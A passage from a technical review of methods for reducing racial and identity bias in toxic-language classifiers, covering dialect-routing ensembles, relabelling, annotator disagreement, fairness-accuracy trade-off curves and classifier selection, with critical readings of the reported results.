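| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
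| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

At 70% coverage, the classifier still misclassified about 12% of the comments about white people that it did not abstain on, compared with less than 1% overall. Abstention reduced errors more slowly after reweighting. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained more.

That last result conflicts with the finding of Jones and colleagues that abstention works well after Group DRO. Surana attributes it to poor calibration, but that alone is not enough to explain it, because moving all scores closer to 0.5 would raise the ECE without changing which comments the classifier defers first. More likely, Group DRO did not train properly. The method is supposed to move weight to the groups with the highest loss, yet the background still held 83% of the weight in Surana's model. Training used batches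 of 16 comments, which rarely include any from a small group, so the weights of small groups probably had few chances to grow.

The study covers one small model, with subgroups of 83 to 566 test comments. When setting the training weights, it assigned each comment to the first identity mentioned in the comment. The standard classifier's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564 on HateXplain without further training, so any threshold or calibration curve fitted to Civil Comments would probably be useless there.

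### Routing dialect text to a specialized classifier

A second classifier can supply information that the first one's score lacks. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, use one to recheck tweets in AAE:

1. An ordinary BERT classifier judges every tweet. If it finds a tweet harmless, that verdict is final.
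2. If it flags the tweet, the Blodgett detector estimates the dialect.
3. If the probability of AAE is at least 0.6, a specialized classifier makes the final decision. Otherwise the flag stands.

Halevy and colleagues built the specialized classifier by first training BERT to predict hidden words in unlabelled AAE tweets, then training it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity datasets. The router can only remove flags, so it can reduce false alarms on AAE but can't catch abuse that the first classifier missed.

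The tests used the Davidson and Founta tweets and two larger collections that add tweets from other datasets. The table shows averages over ten runs, with plain BERT before each arrow and the ensemble after it. The counts of harmless tweets are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Test | AAE tweets without the label | FPR, AAE | FNR, AAE | Accuracy, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, toxic | 13 | 30.8% → 26.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 96.5% → 96.4% |
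| Founta, toxic | 17 | 22.9% → 18.3% | 0.1% → 1.6% | 94.3% → 94.3% |
| Combined, toxic | 26 | 30.0% → 27.7% | 0.8% → 1.6% | 91.5% → 91.4% |
| Combined, hateful | about 560 | 3.5% → 0.8% | 52.4% → 79.5% | 94.3% → 94.2% |

In each of the three toxicity tests, the reduction in FPR amounts to less than one tweet per run. On the Davidson data, Kennedy and colleagues' SOC penalty had a slightly lower FPR of 24.6%. The hate speech test has many more tweets without the label, and the ensemble removed about three quarters of the false alarms there. But it missed four fifths of the AAE tweets labelled hateful, up from about half. Accuracy hardly changed in any test because AAE tweets are a small part of the data.

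The ensemble only slightly narrowed the overall gap in treatment between the two dialects. In the combined toxicity test, plain BERT judged AAE tweets harmless at 5.8% of the rate for other tweets, and the ensemble did so at 7.2%. The specialized classifier also learned from the labels of the original annotators, who had marked 94% of the AAE tweets in that collection as toxic.

Halevy and colleagues examined all 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble misclassified in one run. Ten were labeled toxic but missed, and of these they judged five not toxic and two unclear. The other three were toxic but not in AAE. BERT had correctly flagged them, but the detector mistook them for AAE and the specialized classifier then cleared them. One was a racist attack on Haitians, and another mocked Black speech. Routing tweets by dialect can therefore let through attacks on Black people that imitate their dialect.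 Halevy and colleagues suggest that the specialized classifier had seen few examples of this kind of abuse.

If the detector instead fails to recognize a tweet as AAE, the tweet isn't sent to the specialized classifier and the original flag stands. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would have kept the three toxic tweets away from the specialized classifier. But it would also have reduced the number of test tweets classed as AAE from 502 to 74 in the Davidson data and from 117 to 7 in the Founta data.

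### Combining closed classifiers

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, combine the outputs of three existing classifiers without needing access to their internals. One is Detoxify, a public model based on BERT, and the other two are internal Google models. Together they produce 34 scores for categories such as insults, threats and identity attacks. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, turns these into four scores, for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence. The forest does not need information about which group a text mentions.

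Sturman and colleagues measure fairness in two ways. Average counterfactual variance (ACV) compares versions of a text that differ only in the group. If Cᵢ contains the scores for all versions of text i, then

ACV = (1/N) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)

For example, before debiasing, a request for a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture had a hate score of 0.39, while the same request about Catholic culture had 0.02, a variance of 0.034. After debiasing, the scores were 0.01 and 0.00, and the variance was almost zero.

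ACV would also be zero if every version had the same wrong score, so the sliced average gives the mean score for each group, separately for safe and unsafe texts. A high average for safe texts indicates false alarms, and a low average for unsafe texts indicates missed abuse. Neither ACV nor the sliced average depends on a threshold.

The sliced averages also guide the training:

1. Train a first forest and compute its sliced averages on validation data.
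2. Have a language model rewrite the training texts for other groups, and give each copy the original label. A second language model checks the copies. This step removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts.
3. Draw additional training examples, mostly from the groups with the worst averages.
4. Train a new forest on the result.

In step 3, the probability of drawing an example from group s is

p_s = exp(βL_s) / Σ_r exp(βL_r)

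For safe texts, L_s is the sliced average, and for unsafe texts it is 1 minus the sliced average. The constant β sets how strongly the sampling favours the worst groups. If safe texts about two groups average 0.4 and 0.1, the first group supplies 57% of the additional examples when β is 1 and 95% when β is 10. The constant λ sets how much each additional example counts in training.

| Category | Change in ACV | Change in AU-PRC, original test | Change in AU-PRC, test with swapped groups |
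|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −66.2% | −1.8% | +13.9% |
| Violence | −61.9% | −0.1% | +12.8% |

AU-PRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. The paper's text gives a smaller gain of 11.0% for violence on the swapped test. Sturman and colleagues report only relative changes, so the actual precision and recall are unknown. The higher AU-PRC shows that the forest did not become fairer just by giving every text a similar score. However, some of the gain may be due to training data, because only the new forest was trained on swapped texts like those in the test.

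The forest became fairer by relying less on the scores for identity attacks and sensitive topics. Before debiasing, these scores together accounted for 71.5% of the contributions to its hate score, and both were higher for safe texts about Black people than for those about most other groups. Relying on them less works only if some of the other scores are useful and less biased. The forest does not receive the text itself, so if all three classifiers make the same error on a dialect, it cannot correct them.

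The results also depend heavily on the settings. ACV for safe texts fell by 30% when λ for safe examples was 1, but rose roughly twentyfold when that λ was 0.01. A platform that uses the ensemble must run three classifiers on every text, and may have to retrain the forest whenever the owner of one of those classifiers updates it.

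## When the labels are biased, is the accuracy loss real?

Most of the accuracy losses reported so far come from comparing a classifier's verdicts with annotators' labels. If those labels are biased, a classifier can lose accuracy on the test by being right. The argument has four steps:

1. Annotators label some harmless text as toxic, and they do so more often for some groups than for others.
2. The test set has the same errors as the training set, because the same annotators usually labelled both.
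3. A debiased classifier departs from the labels where they are wrong.
4. Part of its measured loss of accuracy is therefore an artefact of the test.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that accuracy on biased labels encodes past unfairness, so saying that fairness trades off against accuracy amounts to the tautology that fairness trades off against unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false for the same reason.

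### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence that annotators misjudge African American English (AAE). In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive once they knew the dialect. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and others found in 2022 that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Biased labels can therefore also hide abuse. One annotator quoted in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 because much of the AAE was hard to understand.

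Wrong labels are common enough in test sets to matter. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators relabelled 91 comments from German newspaper sites, and all four rejected the existing label for five (5.5%). The paper projects 78 to 96 wrong labels among the 1,592 test comments, but five errors in a sample of 91 are compatible with any error rate from about 2% to 11%. Even 2% is larger than many of the accuracy losses that debiasing studies report.

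The third step is the weakest. Suppose debiasing makes a classifier label as non-toxic k more texts that annotators labelled toxic, and a share w of the annotators' labels on those texts is wrong. Measured against the labels, the classifier loses k correct answers. In fact it gains kw and loses k(1 − w), a net change of k(2w − 1), so true accuracy rises only if more than half of these labels are wrong. With k = 100, the classifier has a net loss of 90 correct answers if 5% of the labels are wrong, but a net gain of 20 if 60% are. The relevant error rate is the one among the texts whose classification changed, not the one in the whole dataset.

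Labels seem to be wrong unusually often when a classifier's answer differs from them. Eilertsen and colleagues had two researchers review the 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts on which their classifier and the label disagreed. The reviewers found problems with 335 of the labels, or 56%. If the classifier was right on all 335 posts, its accuracy would be 86%, not 69%. But HateXplain has three classes, so the classifier could be wrong even where the label was too, and the reviewers did not check posts on which the two agreed. In Halevy and colleagues' smaller review, five of the ten AAE tweets that their ensemble had apparently missed were not toxic, which is exactly the break-even point.

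A direct test of the argument needs two sets of labels for the same cases, one less biased than the other. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used records of 856 school students that include human predictions of how the students would do as well as the actual results. They trained models on the predictions with a range of fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against other human predictions, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy in the first test did worse in the second. Toxicity has no later outcome to test against, so less biased labels for hate speech have to come from other annotators.

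### Learned-Mixin, AFLite and DataMaps

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared methods that keep the labels with one that changes them. They used 86,000 of the Founta tweets, merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class, and fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa.

Learned-Mixin trains two models together. A deliberately biased model sees only the suspect features, such as counts of listed words or the output of the Blodgett dialect detector. The full model reads the whole tweet. Training combines their predictions, b and p:

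p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The factor g(x), which depends on the text x, sets the weight of the biased model. An extra term in the loss keeps g(x) away from zero, since training could otherwise remove the biased model's influence.

Suppose g(x) is 1 and the biased model gives a tweet with a swear word a 90% probability of being toxic. If the label is "toxic", a full model that estimates 50% already produces a combined probability of 90%, so it learns little from this tweet. If the label is "harmless", the full model must lower its estimate to 10% just to bring the combined probability down to 50%. It therefore learns mainly what the swear word can't explain. After training, developers discard the biased model and use the full model alone.

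AFLite and DataMaps select training examples by difficulty, on the theory that shortcuts make examples easy, so they need no list of suspect features. AFLite repeatedly trains simple linear classifiers on parts of the data, tests them on the rest, and removes the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly. DataMaps trains the full model and records the probability the model assigns to each example's label during training. That probability stays high for easy examples and low for hard ones, and fluctuates for ambiguous ones. A wrong label can also make an example hard, so a training set of hard examples may contain a higher share of labelling errors.

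Zhou and colleagues trained each filtered model on a third of the data and compared it with a model trained on a random third. The last two columns of the table are counts calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | FPR, inoffensive identity words | FPR, swear words | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged (of 205) | Toxic tweets with swear words missed (of about 3,030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
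| Standard training | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 133 | 30 |
| Learned-Mixin, swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% | 90 | 590 |
| Learned-Mixin, all listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% | 91 | 460 |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% | 138 | 20 |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% | 139 | 30 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3% | 7.4% | 64.4% | 132 | 20 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 127 | 30 |
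| DataMaps, easy | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% | 124 | 50 |

Training on hard examples reduced false alarms on identity words with no loss of accuracy, but none of the filters helped much with swear words. Listed words were more strongly linked to toxicity in the easy examples than in the full dataset, yet the model trained on the easy examples produced fewer false alarms. So a weaker association in the data does not guarantee a less biased classifier.

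Learned-Mixin greatly reduced false alarms on swear words but lowered accuracy by about four points. The version aimed at swear words classified about 43 more harmless tweets as non-toxic, along with about 550 more that annotators had labelled toxic. On these tweets, true accuracy would rise only if at least 46% of the 550 labels were wrong.

Nobody has relabelled those tweets, so the true loss is unknown. Some of the test labels are certainly doubtful. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, annotators seem to have reacted to a swear word in a tweet whose author complained of being annoying. But Learned-Mixin has no mechanism for targeting wrong labels. It discounts the swear word whether the tweet is a joke or an insult, so much of the loss is probably missed abuse.

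Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 3,000 handwritten sentences. The toxic ones, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell," contain almost no swear words. No model did well, but the one trained with Learned-Mixin recognized these better than the one with standard training, so it had learned something useful besides ignoring swear words.

On the Davidson tweets, Learned-Mixin raised the false positive rate for swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%. Going from 7 to 8 false positives out of only 11 harmless tweets would give these same rates, so the rise may be a single tweet.

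### Changing the labels

The relabelling method assumes that an AAE tweet and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label. Zhou and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier classified its translation as harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to harmless. For instance, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and lost its toxic label.

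This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. Three of the paper's authors checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels are wrong, and training on them makes the classifier more likely to miss abuse.

The next table compares a classifier trained on the new labels with the other methods. The last three columns come from 12,000 tweets by people who reported their own race. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison again assumes that both groups' tweets are equally toxic.

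| Method | F1 | FPR, AAE | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.33 | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% | 5.37 |
| Learned-Mixin, dialect | 92.26 | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% | 5.06 |
| Random third | 92.18 | 16.67% | 8.28% | 13.24% | 4.96 |
| AFLite | 91.94 | 16.84% | 7.32% | 11.64% | 4.33 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 92.45 | 15.99% | 6.75% | 12.17% | 5.42 |
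| DataMaps, hard | 92.61 | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% | 5.31 |
| DataMaps, easy | 91.94 | 19.46% | 8.46% | 16.30% | 7.83 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 91.64 | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% | 3.67 |

Relabelling had the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the smallest gap between authors. The false positive rates are consistent with 394 harmless AAE tweets, of which standard training flagged about 66, hard examples 54 and relabelling 50, so relabelling's lead over hard examples is only about four tweets. The methods differ more clearly in the gap between authors, but training on a random third also narrowed it by 0.4 points, so differences of that size may be chance.

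Training on hard examples reduced false alarms on AAE but hardly changed the gap between Black and white authors, because it lowered the share of flagged tweets by 0.9 points in both groups. Relabelling lowered the share by 2.0 points for Black authors and 0.3 points for white authors.

Zhou and colleagues do not establish why the dialect benefit failed to carry over, but two differences between the tests could explain it. Dialect is only a weak proxy for race. The false positive rate also covers only tweets that annotators labelled harmless, while the comparison by race counts every flag. The false positive rate therefore misses flags on harmless AAE tweets that annotators wrongly labelled toxic, which are the tweets that relabelling targets.

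The fall in F1 from 92.33 to 91.64 may not be a real loss. It corresponds to about 60 more errors in a test set of 12,893 tweets. If doubtful labels on AAE tweets are as common in the test set as in the training data, the test set contains about 170 of them, more than enough to account for the difference. Only relabelling the test set could confirm this.

Zhou and colleagues warn against using machine translation this way in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and language models sometimes produce toxic text, which could make some translations more toxic than others. They recommend having people write the translations and using annotators who speak AAE or are experts in it. Better labels may also help more than additional data. In experiments on data other than hate speech, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels harmed fairness considerably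 more than underrepresenting a group did.

### When annotators disagree

Relabelling assumes that each text has a correct label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, where three crowdworkers labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful. The annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. The test set had 950 disputed posts. On 405 of them, the annotators split only between "offensive" and "hateful". On the other 545, more than a quarter of the test set, at least one annotator labelled the post normal while another labelled it offensive or hateful.

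Carelessness does not seem to explain the splits between "offensive" and "hateful". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either annotator marked as reasons were marked by both. These annotators reacted to much the same words but had different thresholds for calling something hateful.

A model can learn how annotators disagree instead of learning the majority label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for such models, sets two tasks. The first is to predict the distribution of annotators' answers, called a soft label, and the second is to predict each annotator's answer. Muhumuza and colleagues tried both approaches with BERT. For the second, they followed *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) and gave each annotator a separate output layer on a shared encoder, then averaged the predictions of all 106 layers.

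| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence in wrong answers, offensive/hateful splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training cannot recover what the majority vote discards. Their test can't fully show this, because it counts the majority label as correct even for disputed posts, so a model that learned the minority's view would score as less accurate. Averaging 106 predictions also produces something close to a majority vote. The third model's lower confidence is more useful, since it could help a platform send disputed posts to human reviewers.

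Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cluster annotators by how well each pair agrees and take a vote within each cluster, instead of modelling each annotator. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they report better classification than with a single majority vote or a model of every annotator. But they also score the results against the overall majority label, so the gain does not show that the models represent minorities better. In five of the African-language hate speech datasets, a tie between four annotators counts as "hate", which biases the reference labels towards flagging.

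### Labels from members of the affected group

Another remedy is to have the people a text concerns label it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who were neither. Each comment received five ratings from each group.

For about 12% of comments, the African American and LGBTQ raters each differed from the control group by at least one point on a four-point scale. The disagreements went both ways. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control rater, said that a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour was toxic. LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control group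 to call a comment toxic, while African American raters did not differ significantly from it. Similarly, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency for annotators to rate hate against their own group as more severe than others did.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each group's labels. The table gives its AUC on three test sets.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
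|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

Using LGBTQ raters lowered AUC by 0.034 on Civil Comments but raised it by 0.046 on HateCheck, so the change would look like a loss if Civil Comments were the only test. The African American raters' labels showed the opposite pattern. They also improved BPSN AUC for "muslim" but lowered it for "gay" and "queer", so one minority's labels do not necessarily help another. The comments came from news sites and were often about these groups rather than by them, so the study provides little evidence about dialect bias.

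Most annotation projects have few raters from any one minority. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore predict how members of the targeted group would rate a text. One model identifies the group, and another predicts ratings from the text and from what raters said about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. In a check of 100 texts, the model that identifies groups got exactly the right ones for only 58%. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions can treat a group as if all its members agreed, and are not a substitute for recruiting raters from that group.

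Researchers can also prompt language models to annotate as members of a particular group. In *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), models told to answer as Black people rated some reclaimed uses of the n-word as less toxic than models told to answer as conservatives did. The average differences were small and not always conclusive.

For reclaimed slurs, even real members of the group may not supply a usable reference label. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word with the share of Black annotators who would report each post. The average difference was 0.42 when the annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author was not. The posts and scores were the same in both cases, so the measured error tripled solely because the annotators imagined a different author.

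## Comparing methods across the range of trade-offs

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the weight of a penalty on identity words or the number of dimensions left after erasure. Each value produces a different classifier, so a method's possible results form a curve. A paper that reports one accuracy figure and one bias figure gives only one point on that curve. The table gives invented results for two methods at three strengths. The gap is the difference between two groups' false positive rates, in percentage points.

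| Strength | Accuracy, A | Gap, A | Accuracy, B | Gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 92% | 8 | 92% | 10 |
| Medium | 91% | 6 | 91% | 6 |
| Strong | 88% | 2 | 90% | 2 |

A is better at an accuracy of 92%, where its gap is smaller, but B is better at a gap of 2 points, where it is more accurate. Comparing weak A with strong B would not rank them, since one is more accurate and the other fairer. The right choice for a platform depends on how large a gap it will accept.

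When Wang and colleagues compare established debiasing methods with explanation-based ones, they also combine accuracy a and fairness f into a harmonic mean, 2af / (a + f). This makes the methods easy to rank, but it fixes in advance how much accuracy a gain in fairness is worth. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, if fairness is 1 minus the gap in false positive rates, the original classifier scores 0.88 and a classifier that flags nothing scores 0.92.

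### Training for equal accuracy

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, produce the whole curve in one training run. Their measure of unfairness is the accuracy difference, which is accuracy in one group minus accuracy in the other. Training cannot minimize this directly, because accuracy jumps when a score crosses the threshold and otherwise stays constant, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a loss called group accuracy parity (GAP):

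1. Calculate the cross-entropy separately for each group, with more weight on whichever label is rarer. Call the results WCE₁ and WCE₀.
2. Square the difference: GAP = (WCE₁ − WCE₀)².
3. Combine GAP with the weighted cross-entropy on all texts, using a preference α between 0 and 1: α · WCE + (1 − α) · GAP.
4. Train a hypernetwork, which takes α as input and produces the weights of a classifier suited to it.

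The hypernetwork only needs to produce the weights of the final layer, because the encoder stays fixed. An ordinary run took about 100 minutes. The hypernetwork added 60 minutes, and extracting each classifier took another 20, so five values of α took 260 minutes instead of the 500 needed for five ordinary runs. At these speeds, the hypernetwork saves time when a developer wants more than two values. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) likewise trains one model whose balance between accuracy and fairness can change at the time of use. In its experiment on the Jigsaw comments, that model's trade-off curve required one training run, while the curves of the competing methods required 20 models.

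Gupta and colleagues used the Davidson tweets, grouped by whether they were in AAE, and comments from Civil Comments, grouped by whether they mention men or women. They tested a convolutional network, which detects short runs of words, a BiLSTM, which processes text in both directions, and BERT. Before debiasing, all three were less accurate for AAE tweets than for other tweets, by 6.2, 6.9 and 5.9 percentage points respectively. On Civil Comments, the differences between groups were 4.8, 4.5 and 3.9 points. They state that debiasing worked similarly for all three, but they give debiased results only for BERT.

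The next table compares GAP with two other losses. CLA compares each group's cross-entropy with the overall cross-entropy, separately for toxic and harmless texts. ADV is the adversarial method of Xia and colleagues. The accuracy difference is in percentage points.

| Fairness loss | α | Accuracy, Davidson | Difference | F1 | Accuracy, Civil Comments | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
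| None | 1 | 88.9% | 5.9 | 0.71 | 84.7% | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| GAP | 0.5 | 88.1% | 2.7 | 0.69 | 84.5% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| GAP | 0.25 | 87.7% | 1.2 | 0.67 | 84.5% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| GAP | 0 | 87.3% | 0.1 | 0.66 | 84.4% | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| CLA | 0.5 | 88.3% | 3.7 | 0.67 | 84.6% | 3.1 | 0.61 |
| CLA | 0.25 | 87.9% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 84.5% | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| CLA | 0 | 87.6% | 0.9 | 0.64 | 84.4% | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| ADV | 0.5 | 87.4% | 3.2 | 0.65 | 83.9% | 2.9 | 0.60 |
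| ADV | 0.25 | 86.8% | 2.7 | 0.64 | 83.8% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| ADV | 0 | 86.3% | 2.4 | 0.61 | 83.6% | 1.3 | 0.55 |

GAP and CLA have nearly the same trade-off curve between accuracy and accuracy difference, though GAP gets further along it. With linear interpolation between the settings, their accuracies at the same accuracy difference are within about 0.1 points of each other on both datasets, less than the variation between runs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that GAP gives the best trade-off at each α, but the same α does not mean the same strength for different losses. GAP's F1 is about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than CLA's at the same accuracy difference. ADV is worse on both accuracy and F1, but it was originally designed to reduce false positives, which this test does not measure.

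F1 fell more than accuracy did. On Civil Comments, GAP lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but F1 by 0.07. Accuracy is not informative on this dataset because about 14% of the selected comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 86% of the time, more often than any classifier in the table.

The results at α = 0 are odd because nothing in the formula then rewards accuracy. A classifier could make the two losses equal by performing equally badly on both groups. But the results match, to within rounding, those of a separate experiment that added the fairness loss to the cross-entropy as a penalty, so the cross-entropy probably still influenced training at α = 0.

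### What equal accuracy can hide

Gupta and colleagues say they do not claim that equal accuracy should take priority over other notions of fairness. It is a weak notion because it treats false alarms and missed abuse as interchangeable. In the example of 1,000 comments, suppose a classifier flags all 60 toxic identity comments and 20 harmless ones, but no background comments. Its accuracy is 90% in both sets, yet it flags 14% of harmless identity comments and no harmless background comments, and it misses all the background abuse.

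The Davidson data come close to this situation. Annotators labelled only 302 (3.3%) of the 9,027 AAE tweets harmless, so a classifier that flagged every AAE tweet would be 96.7% accurate on them. Gupta and colleagues' original BERT classifier was wrong on 15.5% of AAE tweets. If the test set has the same mix of labels, at most 3.3 points of that error can be false alarms, and the rest must be tweets labelled toxic that the classifier didn't flag.

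With GAP, accuracy on AAE rose from 84.5% to 87.3%. A drop in false positives could account for the whole gain only if the false positive rate had fallen by 83 percentage points, so most of the gain almost certainly came from flagging more AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic. Since some of those labels are probably wrong, equalizing accuracy may have made the dialect bias worse. The article doesn't report the false positive rates needed to check this. The test set may also differ from the full dataset, because the reported accuracies imply that 26% of its tweets were AAE, compared with 36% in the full dataset.

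Sap and colleagues' classifier for the same dataset was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned tweets, even though its false positive rate on AAE tweets was five times as high. Judged by equal accuracy, the classifier favoured AAE, and a developer could close the gap by adding errors on AAE tweets.

The GAP loss also tracks accuracy only loosely. A correct prediction with 90% confidence has an unweighted loss of 0.11 and one with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.51, but both count the same towards accuracy. Two groups can therefore have equal accuracy but unequal losses, although Gupta and colleagues claim a one-to-one correspondence.

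### Differences between models, seeds and datasets

Even without debiasing, classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in fairness. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned 14 language models with between 12 million and 400 million parameters. The disparity in error rates differed by 0.10 between the best and worst models on the Jigsaw data and by 0.15 on HateXplain, while balanced accuracy varied less.

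Larger models tended to be slightly fairer, but size accounted for only 13% of the variation in disparity on Jigsaw (correlation −0.36) and 4% on HateXplain (−0.19). The models also differed in architecture and training text, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

The random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layers, changed disparity by up to 0.05 on Jigsaw. On HateXplain, disparity for religion varied across seeds by 0.15 or more in several models. The range of 0.11 to 0.30 mentioned above for one large model suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06 if there were about eleven runs. Distinguishing a true reduction of 0.05 from chance would then take at least a dozen runs with the debiasing method and another dozen with standard training. Many debiasing studies used between one and five runs.

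The amount of training data can also affect disparity. On Jigsaw, disparity generally kept falling as Baldini and colleagues added data, even after accuracy had stopped improving. On the much smaller HateXplain, accuracy was still rising when all the data had been used, and disparity went up and down. A debiasing method tested on a small sample may therefore get credit for an improvement that more data would also have produced.

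A single figure for "religion" can also hide differences between religious groups. When Baldini and colleagues corrected BERT's scores for religion as a whole, the disparity fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for comments mentioning Muslims and from 0.10 to 0.03 for those mentioning Christians, but stayed at 0.06 for those mentioning Jews.

### Selecting among 56 language models

If models vary this much, a platform could test several and keep the best. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, propose a way to do this while the models are in use, without running every model on every comment. They give each model a the score

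Uₐ = ρₐ − λgₐ − cₐ

where ρₐ is its accuracy, gₐ is the difference between the groups in the share of comments it flags, and cₐ is the cost of using it. The weight λ expresses how much accuracy the platform would give up for a smaller gap.

ρₐ and gₐ are unknown at first, so the system uses Thompson sampling. For each new comment, it draws a plausible accuracy and plausible flag rates for every model, based on the results so far, and sends the comment to the model with the highest score. Draws for a rarely used model vary widely, so it still gets chosen occasionally, and the draws vary less as evidence accumulates. The system can update flag rates immediately because they need no toxicity labels, but it can update accuracy only after a comment is labeled.

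Rare groups slow this down because one fairness term in the bound on total losses is proportional to λ/√π, where π is the rarer group's share of the comments. That term is about seven times as large for a group mentioned in 1% of comments as for one mentioned in half.

The toxicity test used the answers of 56 language models to 2,000 prompts from Civil Comments, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning white people. After 50,000 comments drawn from this set, Thompson sampling had lost an average of 1.9 points of accuracy compared with always using the most accurate model. Taking turns between the models lost 16.7 points. When only the parity gap counted, Thompson sampling lost 0.5 points and taking turns lost 12.9.

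The method works well as a search, but what it finds depends on the score. The table lists some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 71.2% | 2.0 |
| Four models, including OpenAI's text-ada-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 |
| OPT 66B | 29.5% | 0.2 |

Llama 2 and RedPajama are almost equally accurate, but one has a fairness gap more than twice as large as the other's, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would ignore that difference.

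Toxic comments make up 29.4% of the prompts, so answering "not toxic" every time gives an accuracy of 70.6% and a gap of zero. The four models with exactly those results were almost certainly doing that, and OPT 66B must have flagged nearly everything. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than flagging nothing. With the figures in the table, those four models have the best score once λ exceeds 0.3, so a platform that valued fairness this highly would apparently end up with no moderation.

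All 56 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence of how current models compare. But the problem with the score would remain with newer models as long as it rewards equal flag rates without requiring the classifier to catch any abuse.

Kher and colleagues also applied the method to people. They randomly divided crowdworkers who had judged tweets from the Davidson dataset into ten panels and took each panel's majority votes. The panels' accuracy ranged from 74% to 83%, and their parity gaps between AAE and other tweets ranged from 1.2 to 12.6 points, so random differences in who reviews the tweets can matter as much as many debiasing methods do. The most accurate panel had the largest gap.

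### Rules for a fair comparison

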